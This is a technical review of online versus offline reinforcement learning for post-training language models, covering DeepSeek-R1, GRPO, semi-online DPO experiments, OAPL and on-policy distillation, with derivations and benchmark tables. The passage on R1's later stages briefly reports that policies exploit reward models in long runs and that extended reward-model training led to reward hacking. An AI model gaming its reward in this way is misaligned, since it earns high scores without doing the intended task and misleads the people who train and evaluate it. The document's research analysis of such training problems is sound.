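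Anand and colleagues recommend stopping early, and they also tried changing the data. In a repeat run, the smallest model's best checkpoint scored 42%. After further training on different human submissions to the same problems, it scored 46%, and a second change of data brought no further gain. The four-point gain may be chance, since the same settings had given 48% in the main experiment. They also propose sampling new wrong answers from the model after each pass, which would make the training semi-online.

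## The case for sampling fresh answers throughout training

Anand and colleagues propose sampling new wrong answers after each pass because an improving policy needs examples that its earlier versions could hardly have written. Supporters of online training take this idea much further. DeepSeek-R1 made online training the usual approach for reasoning models in 2025, but engineers had already been training language models online for years, simply because PPO, the standard algorithm of the time, needs recent answers from the policy.

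### From InstructGPT to o1

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022. Its developers fine-tuned a pretrained model on human demonstrations, trained a reward model on human rankings of answers, and then ran PPO on new answers that the policy generated throughout training. Lambert credits this kind of training with ChatGPT's success, but he also says that preference training mostly changes a model's style and improves its ability less. That may help explain why many developers could switch to offline DPO in 2023 and still produce good chat models.

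To improve reasoning, researchers often trained models in rounds. In STaR, a method from 2022, the model writes out its reasoning for each problem, and the researchers fine-tune it on the attempts that reach the right answer, then repeat. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Its December version solved 79.2% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. A month earlier, the Tülu 3 team had trained an ordinary chat model with an added stage of reinforcement learning against verifiers. OpenAI had not published its training method for o1, so other developers had to guess at it.

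In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes two models. R1-Zero learned to reason through online reinforcement learning alone, while R1, the finished product, went through both online and offline stages.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. They deliberately skipped supervised fine-tuning. They suspected that human solutions would limit the model, because people often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led them to an answer.

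The questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, and each had an answer that a program could check. The researchers excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. They put each question into a short template that asks for the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another, and gave no advice on how to reason. Training then repeated one cycle:

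1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 512 questions, which makes 8,192 rollouts.
2. A program scores them. A mathematics answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, while code has to pass a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, is for using the tags correctly.
3. GRPO compares the 16 answers to each question and gives each one an advantage.
4. The optimizer splits the rollouts at random into 16 batches of 512 and makes one update on each.
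5. The generator receives the new weights, and the cycle starts again with new answers.

The run lasted 10,400 updates, or 650 cycles, and used about 5.3 million answers. Guo and colleagues describe this as 1.6 passes through the questions, but their count of about 80,000 reasoning questions would make it roughly four. By either count, the policy trained on each question only a few times, each time using newly generated answers.

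R1-Zero's generator got new weights only once per cycle, so the answers in each cycle's last batch came from weights that were 15 updates old. This corresponds to $s = 16$ on the scale that Lanchantin and colleagues use, which is between two of their semi-online settings. R1-Zero, the most influential example of online training, therefore did not sample fresh answers for every update.

DeepSeek also constrained the policy only loosely. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 updates, so the policy could keep moving away from the base model. For the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1 itself, the researchers set the clipping parameter $\varepsilon$ to 10, where 0.2 is typical. The lower limit then has no effect, and the upper limit blocks further increases only for tokens that have already become 11 times as probable.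 The researchers found that lower values of $\varepsilon$ could cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while higher values could make training unstable.

### What changed during the run

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers sampled 16 answers per problem and took the most common result, accuracy reached 86.7%. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, R1-Zero soon solved 90% to 95% of the problems in the three easiest levels and remained in that range. On the hardest level, it improved from about 55% to 90% during training.

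The answers also grew steadily longer, although neither reward favored length. Guo and colleagues attribute this entirely to the model's own adaptation, which slightly overstates the case. Both accuracy and length jumped when they raised the cap on answers from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after update 8,200.

To track changes in the model's reasoning, three experts listed words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after update 8,000. In one example, an intermediate version of the model stops partway through its algebra, writes that it has had an "aha moment", and starts again from the original equation.

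Word counts are weak evidence about reasoning, because longer answers contain more words of every kind and the late surge in "wait" came at about the same time as the higher cap. The gains in accuracy are much harder to dismiss, but they don't show whether the policy acquired new abilities or came to use existing ones more reliably. Distinguishing between the two requires tests with many attempts per problem.

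Another doubt is that DeepSeek-V3-Base may have picked up some of its reasoning from OpenAI's models, because the web pages used to pretrain it included many answers those models had written. To check this, Guo and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on traces of o1's reasoning in the pretraining data.

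### Why a starting dataset runs out

GRPO needs groups that contain both right and wrong answers in order to learn. Which questions produce such groups depends on the policy's current ability, and this is the reason for sampling fresh answers during training.

If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one, so a dataset sampled from that model would almost certainly contain only failures on this problem. Lu and colleagues dropped such questions from their offline dataset. If training on easier problems then raises the success rate to one in ten, a new group of 16 has an 81% chance of containing both correct and incorrect answers, and the policy can start to learn from the problem. At a success rate of 99.9%, that chance falls back to 1.6%, and the policy has little left to learn from it. Online sampling adjusts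 to these changes automatically because it draws new answers from the current policy.

Importance ratios can give an old answer more weight, but they can't add a solution that was never sampled. This problem is greatest for long reasoning. If a base model rarely writes more than a few hundred tokens, its answers will include almost no solutions that follow a wrong approach for several pages, then identify the error and recover.

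Recorded mistakes go out of date too as the policy changes. An early policy might fail because it puts its answer in the wrong place, and a later one because it abandons a sound approach too soon. Once the early mistake has become unlikely, training against more examples of it changes the policy little, and the original data may not contain the later mistake.

R1-Zero's results fit this account, since performance on easy problems stopped improving early while performance on hard ones kept rising. But Guo and colleagues did not train a second copy of the base model on a fixed set of its own answers, so their experiment can't show how much of the gain came from fresh sampling. The argument also assumes that the fixed answers come from the initial policy. If a stronger model exists, it could write the missing solutions in advance.

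Fresh sampling works only if the policy sometimes succeeds. In DeepSeek's early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, online training did not meaningfully improve results on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. DeepSeek saw large gains only with models of at least 32 billion parameters. The later success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that extensive pretraining on mathematics can partly make up for a model's small size.

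### What made constant sampling affordable

Every new answer needs a score, which in preference training comes from a reward model. The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people have rated, so developers may have to collect new ratings and retrain it as the policy changes. Guo and colleagues avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because of this retraining, and because a policy learns to exploit them in long runs. A program that compares a result with a known answer takes very little compute and works equally well throughout training.

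GRPO removed PPO's value model, which is usually about as large as the policy and so takes up a lot of memory and compute. The value model must also predict the final reward from a partial answer, which is difficult in long reasoning because the policy may later revise or contradict that answer.

GRPO's advantage over PPO is mostly practical. Guo and colleagues compared the two on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the usual value of 0.95 for $\lambda$, which determines how much the advantages rely on the value model's predictions. With $\lambda = 1$, which relies more on the final reward, PPO came close to GRPO. But tuning $\lambda$ takes extra runs, and the value model still has to fit in memory.

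The resources that DeepSeek reports are modest for a model of this size:

| Part of the work | Hardware and time | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Data for supervised fine-tuning | Not broken down | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 H800 GPUs for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

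The sums are correct, since 512 GPUs for 198 hours is 101,376 GPU-hours and 512 for 80 hours is 40,960. The only discrepancy is that Guo and colleagues also describe the R1 run as taking "about 4 days". A full 96 hours would add about 8,000 GPU-hours, or $16,000. R1-Zero cost roughly four cents per answer, including generation and training.

The $294,000 is an estimate based on an assumed rental price, and it covers only the last part of the work. DeepSeek had already spent about $6 million on the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The estimate also excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model with other GPUs. Still, judging by these figures, a developer who already has a strong base model can add online training for about a twentieth of what the base model cost.

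Sampling fresh answers throughout training depends on fast scoring. Software-engineering tasks can take a long time to test, and online training has to wait for the results. Guo and colleagues therefore did little reinforcement learning on such tasks, and R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. For later versions, they suggested either asynchronous scoring or offline rejection sampling.

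### The offline stages of R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it did poorly on writing and general questions. To fix these problems, DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model in four stages, two offline and two online.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, known as cold-start data. R1-Zero generated the original solutions, and the researchers kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The next stage was online training much like R1-Zero's, with an extra reward for staying in one language.

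In the third stage, the researchers used rejection sampling. They sampled several answers to each question from the second-stage policy and kept about 600,000 correct ones. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the combined set. The last stage was 1,700 updates of online training. The researchers used reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400 updates, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

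| Model | Most recent training | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Online RL on the base model | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1, stage 1 | SFT on cold-start data | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1, stage 2 | Online RL | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, stage 3 | SFT of the base model on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, final | Online RL | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another language model to judge answers to everyday requests.

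In the third stage, the researchers went back to the base model and trained it on a fixed set of answers. The resulting model did slightly better on AIME than the one that had written the answers, but the difference is about one problem out of 30, so it would be safer to call the two equal. Supervised training was therefore enough to transfer strong reasoning once the answers existed, which counts against the view that only online training can produce it. However, DeepSeek had needed online training to obtain those answers.

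The final online stage added little in mathematics but raised the AlpacaEval score by 25 points. R1-Zero, which had no offline stage, still beat R1 on some tests, scoring 88.1% to R1's 78.8% on problems from a Chinese mathematics olympiad. The offline stages made the model much more useful but may have made it somewhat worse at mathematics.

### Distillation compared with direct reinforcement learning

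DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train smaller models through supervised fine-tuning alone. Training one model on another's outputs is known as distillation. To test whether a smaller model could do as well by learning from its own answers, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B online for more than 10,000 updates, with the same group and batch sizes as R1-Zero.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
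|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| SFT on DeepSeek's examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation scored highest on all four benchmarks, two of which cover graduate-level science and programming. Training the student also took much less compute, because it needed only two or three passes over a fixed dataset, while the online run had to generate more than five million answers.

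This was not a controlled comparison of offline and online reinforcement learning, because the distilled model copied solutions from a teacher that had about twenty times as many parameters and had learned to write them through online training. For a small model, access to much better answers can matter more than fresh answers of its own. This supports the offline view for developers who have a strong teacher, as was the case for PCL-Reasoner-V1.5.

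Guo and colleagues similarly conclude that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. They didn't try online training after distillation, although they thought it could help a great deal. That combination would resemble R1's pipeline, in which supervised training comes before each online stage.

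### What open-weight developers use now

R1 was influential partly because of its scores and partly because DeepSeek was open about it, releasing the weights and publishing its settings. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand". Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* in September 2025, in an article reprinted by Scientific American, that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models. This popularity is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because developers tend to adopt methods with public recipes and working software.

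Online training has since spread from mathematics to agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as search engines and code interpreters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as rapidly becoming the standard method for training them. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K2 model partly through interaction with real and synthetic environments (*Kimi K2*, 2025). It then extended reinforcement learning to text and images together in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Reinforcement learning also has a prominent role in the training of a 2.8-trillion-parameter successor, described in *Kimi K3* (2026).

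DeepSeek's earlier models went through a final stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces that stage with on-policy distillation, in which a single student model learns from more than ten specialists. The company first trains a separate specialist for each area, such as mathematics, coding or agent tasks, using supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO.

The student writes its own answers, and the teachers supply a probability for each token. The loss is the KL divergence that normally keeps a policy near its reference, with a teacher in the reference policy's place. Since this divergence is an average over the student's answers, the student has to keep generating new ones. In the simplest version, the update is an ordinary policy gradient with this advantage for each token:

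$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the student gave its chosen token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3 and the token becomes less probable. If the student's probability was 0.4 and the teacher's is 0.8, the advantage is +0.69. Each token gets its own advantage, whereas GRPO assigns one to the whole answer. DeepSeek found this version noisy and often unstable, so it instead compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position.

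Zhipu AI instead uses the simpler version to restore skills that its model, GLM-5, lost during training. The model goes through one stage of reinforcement learning for reasoning and another for general tasks, and each stage can damage skills learned earlier. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a final stage in which checkpoints from the earlier stages act as teachers. The teachers' probabilities replace the comparison within a group of answers, so one answer per prompt is enough.

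In early 2025, DeepSeek trained small models to imitate R1's finished answers from a fixed dataset. Alibaba then used on-policy distillation in Qwen3 to pass abilities from large models to smaller ones, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists similar stages in Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2. In these newer pipelines, the student still learns from a stronger or more specialized teacher, but on answers it has just written.

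## The case for sampling often but not at every step

R1-Zero, the best-known example of online training, refreshed its generator's weights only once every 16 updates. Some researchers therefore think the choice between offline and online training matters less than how old the answers can be before learning suffers. If a policy can learn from answers a hundred updates old, engineers can keep much of the simplicity of a fixed dataset while still training the policy on new answers as it improves.

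Age is only a rough guide to how outdated an answer is. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), which presents a method for training agents, distinguishes policy lag from policy drift. Drift is how far the current policy's token probabilities have moved from those of the policy that generated the answer. A hundred small updates can cause less drift than five large ones. Experimenters usually vary the lag because they can set it directly, so their results also depend on the learning rate and other settings.

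### Meta's comparison of refresh intervals

In the most direct test, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO at several values of $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the generator. They also trained it with GRPO at $s = 1$.

The mathematics problems came from NuminaMath, a public collection. The researchers left out proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems, which gave them about 257,000 problems for training. For each problem the generator wrote several answers, a program marked them, and DPO trained on one correct and one incorrect answer picked at random. If the answers were all correct or all incorrect, training skipped the problem. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard errors in brackets:

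| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed model) | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

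On Math500, offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain, and refreshing every 100 updates was enough to achieve the rest. The NuminaMath test has 1,980 problems, which makes it the most precise of the three. Offline DPO scored 36.4% on it, and the other four methods scored between 38.8% and 39.6%. The differences among those four are small enough to be noise. The standard errors cover only the randomness in 50 sampled solutions per problem, so a second training run might differ by more.

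An interval of 100 updates is still quite short. At 64 problems per update, one pass over the training set takes about 4,000 updates, so the generator would get new weights about 40 times per pass, compared with once in the usual form of iterative DPO.

On mathematics, these runs differed in their reference policy as well as their schedule. The semi-online and online DPO runs updated the reference policy along with the generator, while the offline run kept the original, so the KL penalty held that run closer to the seed model. This may explain part of the gap on mathematics, but it can't explain the gap on open-ended requests, where every run kept the original reference.

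For those requests, Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model scored the answers, and DPO trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answer to each prompt. Two versions of GPT-4 then judged the finished models on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length, and on Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts. The middle two column headings in the paper's table of these results appear to be swapped, because its GPT-4o scores agree with a later table only if those headings change places. With that correction, the scores are:

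| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed model) | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

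Averaged over the two judges, the AlpacaEval win rate was 46% for offline DPO, 71% at $s = 10$ and 73% for online DPO. The offline run was probably at a disadvantage. At 32 prompts per update, 1,500 updates go through 1,000 prompts 48 times. The online run trained on new answers at each pass, but an offline run of that length would have repeated the same 1,000 pairs. The researchers picked the best checkpoint on held-out prompts, which limits the damage from repetition, but a larger set of prompts would have been a fairer test.

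They also tried $s = 100$ on this task and found it too unstable. One likely reason is that the generator would have gone about three full passes over the prompts without new weights. The settings also differed from those for mathematics. The KL penalty was ten times weaker, the reference model stayed fixed, and Adam's epsilon, a constant in the optimizer, was much smaller. Lanchantin and colleagues report that raising epsilon made sudden divergence less common. So the failure doesn't show that open-ended tasks generally need fresher answers.

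Frequent refreshing did not prevent other kinds of collapse. When the researchers ran online DPO on mathematics with a fixed reference, the answers became extremely short and accuracy fell. Early in training, the model's short answers were correct more often than its long ones, which probably taught the policy to keep answers short even when this made them less accurate. Updating the reference made this collapse less likely, and in stable runs the answers gradually grew longer. On open-ended requests, answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher rewards, so the researchers divided rewards by length when they chose checkpoints.

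The policy's outputs also became less varied. On mathematics, the average entropy of the next-token distribution fell sharply in every run except the offline one, and an entropy bonus did not reliably prevent this. Offline DPO may also have lost variety without the measurement showing it, because the researchers measured entropy on the rollouts, which in that run came from the starting model.

Training on fresh answers to one kind of task helped little with the other. Online DPO on open-ended requests alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, and training on mathematics alone raised the AlpacaEval score, as judged by GPT-4o, only from 32.0 to 36.2. A run that mixed the two scored 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval, about as good as the specialized runs. When the researchers trained on one task after the other, the order mattered. Finishing with mathematics left the model good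 at both, with 54.7% on Math500 and 71.9 on AlpacaEval, while finishing with open-ended requests lowered Math500 accuracy to 33.3%.

All of these results come from a single seed model, a limitation that Lanchantin and colleagues acknowledge and attribute to their computing budget. Meta had already post-trained the model, and answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, a small fraction of R1-Zero's limit, so the results may not carry over to long reasoning.

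### Iterative DPO

Iterative DPO, which refreshes the generator far less often, also provides evidence for resampling. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), iterative DPO consistently had a higher win rate against their shared supervised starting model than offline DPO did.

The same paper suggests that better labels may account for some of this. Iterative DPO fits a separate preference model to the original data and uses it to label each new batch of answers. That model was more accurate on generated answers than the implicit reward that DPO learns. If better labels explain part of the benefit, developers could get that part by improving the labels on a fixed dataset. The paper proposes an offline method for doing so, to avoid having to generate and label answers again in every round.

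### How OAPL learns from old answers

DPO can use old answers because its loss contains no importance ratio, but it takes only two answers from each group and ignores how far apart their rewards are. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell et al., 2026) introduces OAPL, short for "optimal advantage-based policy optimization with lagged inference policy". Its loss uses the whole group and also needs no ratio correction.

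OAPL begins with the usual objective of reward minus a KL penalty, but puts the lagged generator, $\pi_{\text{gen}}$, in the place of the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{gen}})$$

The penalty now limits how far the policy moves between one synchronization and the next, and nothing ties it to the original model. The optimum has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, with the generator as the reference policy, so taking logarithms gives

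$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x), \qquad V^*(x) = \beta \log Z(x) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{gen}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]$$

The quantity $V^*(x)$ is the optimal value, the best result that any policy can achieve on the prompt after subtracting the KL penalty. This term cancels in DPO, but OAPL estimates it. The average in the formula is over the generator's own answers, so a group of $G$ rollouts is enough:

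$$\hat{V}(x) = \beta \log\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \exp(r_i/\beta)\right)$$

Subtracting this estimate from each reward gives an advantage, $A_i = r_i - \hat{V}(x)$. Let $h_i$ be the answer's log-ratio: the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy, minus the logarithm of its probability under the generator. According to the equation for the optimum, $\beta h_i$ should equal $A_i$, and OAPL fits the policy to that target by least squares:

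$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OAPL}} = \sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(\beta h_i - A_i\big)^2$$

The equation holds for every possible answer, so if the value estimate is exact, the optimal policy minimizes this loss however old the rollouts are. But the estimate requires every answer in a group to come from the same generator, so OAPL discards all stored answers whenever it copies new weights to the generator.

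For the group of eight answers with two correct, the estimated value at $\beta = 1$ is $\log[(2e + 6)/8] = 0.357$, so each correct answer has an advantage of $+0.643$ and each wrong one has an advantage of $-0.357$. The loss is zero when each correct answer is $e^{0.643} = 1.90$ times as probable as it was under the generator and each wrong one is $0.70$ times as probable. If the generator solves the problem a quarter of the time, the new policy would solve it 47.5% of the time, which matches the closed-form optimum.

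The choice of $\beta$ determines what counts as a good result for the group:

| $\beta$ | Estimated value | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.861 | +0.139 | −0.861 |
| 1 | 0.357 | +0.643 | −0.357 |
| Very large | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the value approaches the best reward in the group. Correct answers then have advantages near zero, so the advantages only make wrong answers less probable. As $\beta$ grows, the value approaches the average reward, and the advantages approach those in the version of GRPO that Lanchantin and colleagues used. When a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero at any $\beta$.

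Differentiating the loss shows how OAPL relates to a policy gradient. Up to a constant, each answer moves the weights in the direction

$$\big(A_i - \beta h_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Just after a synchronization, the log-ratio is zero and the update is an ordinary policy gradient. As a correct answer becomes more probable, the second term cancels more of its advantage. The update stops raising the answer's probability once it reaches its target, and lowers it if it overshoots. Ritter and colleagues point out that clipping, by contrast, won't bring the policy back if one large update takes it well outside the clipping range.

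In their experiments, Ritter and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 for the value estimate and to 0.001 in the squared loss. The advantages in the example stay at $+0.643$ and $-0.357$, but the target log-ratio for a correct answer rises from 0.643 to 643. Spread evenly over a 10,000-token answer, a log-ratio of 643 makes each token about 6.6% more probable. The restraint is therefore very weak, and the closed-form optimum no longer minimizes the loss. The derivation motivates the form of the loss but doesn't explain why these settings worked.

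### Results in mathematics and code

For mathematics, Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small reasoning model, with answers of up to 16,384 tokens. They refreshed OAPL's generator every 50 updates and compared OAPL with a version of GRPO that had an importance-ratio correction and a lag of at most one update. The test problems came from the AIME 2025, HMMT and BRUMO competitions.

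OAPL did better than GRPO on all three, whether the model had one, five or ten attempts per problem. It also trained more steadily, and a further run with a refresh every 100 updates remained stable. The comparison somewhat favors OAPL, because the researchers tried four combinations of its two $\beta$ values and report no similar search for GRPO. They also report each run's highest accuracy, averaged over three runs. Even so, GRPO trained on much fresher answers without visible benefit.

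OAPL still had a higher average pass@k than GRPO with up to 256 attempts per problem, and both methods beat the untrained model across a wide range of $k$. OAPL also kept its entropy, while GRPO's collapsed. Ritter and colleagues attribute this to refreshing the generator infrequently and to the KL penalty toward it. Infrequent refreshing alone is unlikely to preserve entropy, since Meta's semi-online DPO runs also lost entropy on mathematics.

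The code experiment was close to offline training, with only two rounds of generation. The starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one of the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Other developers had already used it to build DeepCoder, an open coding model, with a modified form of GRPO. Ritter and colleagues worked from the same prompts:

1. The starting model wrote eight answers to every prompt, and the researchers dropped the prompts with no correct answer.
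2. They trained for one pass over the remaining answers, which took about 400 updates.
3. The resulting model wrote new answers to 4,000 randomly chosen prompts.
4. They trained for four passes over these answers, tested the model after each pass and reported the best result.

Four passes over 32,000 answers, at 256 answers per update, take about 500 updates, so the lag near the end was even longer than in the first round. The finished model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder on 279 LiveCodeBench programming problems at every number of attempts tested. It had trained on about 200,000 generated answers, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder, or about 580,000 if the DeepCoder answers with a lower length limit are counted as half an answer each.

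DeepCoder's developers had published a score of 60.6%, but Ritter and colleagues measured a lower one, and some other users couldn't reproduce the published score either. Ritter and colleagues tested both models under the same conditions, so the comparison is still informative, but it doesn't show that OAPL would reach 60.6%. The two training recipes also differ in more than their loss and schedule. The result suggests that two rounds of sampling can be enough for a distilled model that already reasons well.

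### Why OAPL needs two values of β

Researchers at the advertising company Criteo offered an explanation for the two values. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, worked out which policy the squared loss favors once the probabilities of all answers have to sum to one. Let $\rho(y)$ be an answer's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the generator. Then

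$$\log \rho(y) + \tau\,\rho(y) = \frac{A(y)}{\beta}$$

where $\tau$ is a number that depends on the prompt and makes the probabilities add up. If $\tau$ is zero, the result is the exponential formula from the derivation. If it is positive, good answers gain less over bad ones than that formula prescribes, which protects the policy from putting too much trust in a few lucky samples. If it is negative, good answers gain more, and small errors in the advantages can change the target a great deal.

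$\tau$ is positive if the average of $\exp(A/\beta)$ over the generator's answers exceeds 1 and negative if the average is below 1. When OAPL uses the same $\beta$ in the value estimate and the loss, the average is exactly 1 within each sampled group. But an answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group. Using each answer's expected advantage brings the average below 1, so the loss has an unstable target. A much larger $\beta$ in the value estimate puts the average well above 1, which would explain why Ritter and colleagues got good results with 1 in the value estimate and 0.001 in the loss.

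The group of eight also suggests a simpler reason. With $\beta = 0.001$ in both places, a correct answer has an advantage of about $+0.001$ and a wrong one about $-0.999$, so at the start of each cycle, training almost entirely lowers the probability of wrong answers rather than raising that of correct ones.

Sakhi and colleagues propose dropping the value estimate and using $A_i = r_i - \bar{r} + \beta$, where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward. They prove that this choice keeps $\tau$ at 1 or above. At $\beta = 0.1$, the group of eight would have advantages of $+0.85$ and $-0.15$.

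They tested both versions on Qwen3-8B. At a lag of 32 updates, OAPL with a single $\beta$ collapsed when $\beta$ was small, while their version remained stable at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Their version also stayed stable at lags of 128 and 256, where OAPL either lost its entropy or became erratic. These results support their account of why two values help. They don't show that the new method is better than the two-value version of OAPL that Ritter and colleagues use, because the experiments did not include it.

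### OAPL on a larger model

The largest published application of OAPL comes from Databricks, a software company where some of OAPL's inventors work, so it isn't an independent replication. *KARL* (2026) describes search agents trained with OAPL from GLM 4.5 Air, a large mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only part of its network for each token). GRPO often needs extra measures to stabilize training on such models, but the Databricks team reports that OAPL trained stably without them.

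The team trained each agent in two or three rounds, with new rollouts for each round. One agent trained only on TREC-Biogen, which involves writing reports from biomedical papers, and its score rose from 66.0 to 85.0 over three rounds. Scores rose in every round and showed no sign of leveling off. Another agent trained on BrowseComp-Plus, which involves tracking down obscure facts, and improved from 44.7 to 59.6. A third agent trained on both tasks for two rounds and scored 80.2 on TREC-Biogen and 58.5 on BrowseComp-Plus.

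A second round was useful because the first had changed the policy's behavior, and more training on the first round's rollouts would have corrected problems that no longer occurred. In the first round, the median rollout for BrowseComp-Plus took 50 steps, and many rollouts reached the 200-step limit without settling on an answer. After one round of training, the median was 20 steps, and rollouts no longer clustered at the limit.

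The latest model also wrote new questions for each round, and the team adjusted their difficulty to match. The number of TREC-Biogen questions nearly doubled between the first and second rounds of the combined agent's training, so some of the improvement may come from more and better questions. The team also did not train a GRPO model for comparison.

### How much lag a policy can tolerate

Answers from a slightly older policy seem to be about as good as fresh ones. *DORA* compares answers from the current policy with answers from a policy one update older. The older answers had a pass rate of 55.6%, against 58.9% for the fresh ones, but they were also 47% longer at the median. Hard problems take longer to answer, so their answers are more likely to arrive after an update. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap in pass rate disappeared. A policy might still learn less from the older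 answers.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that raising the maximum lag allowed for the answers used in training slows early progress. An answer can age both while the generator is writing it and while it waits in a queue for the trainer, so engineers may need to control both delays.

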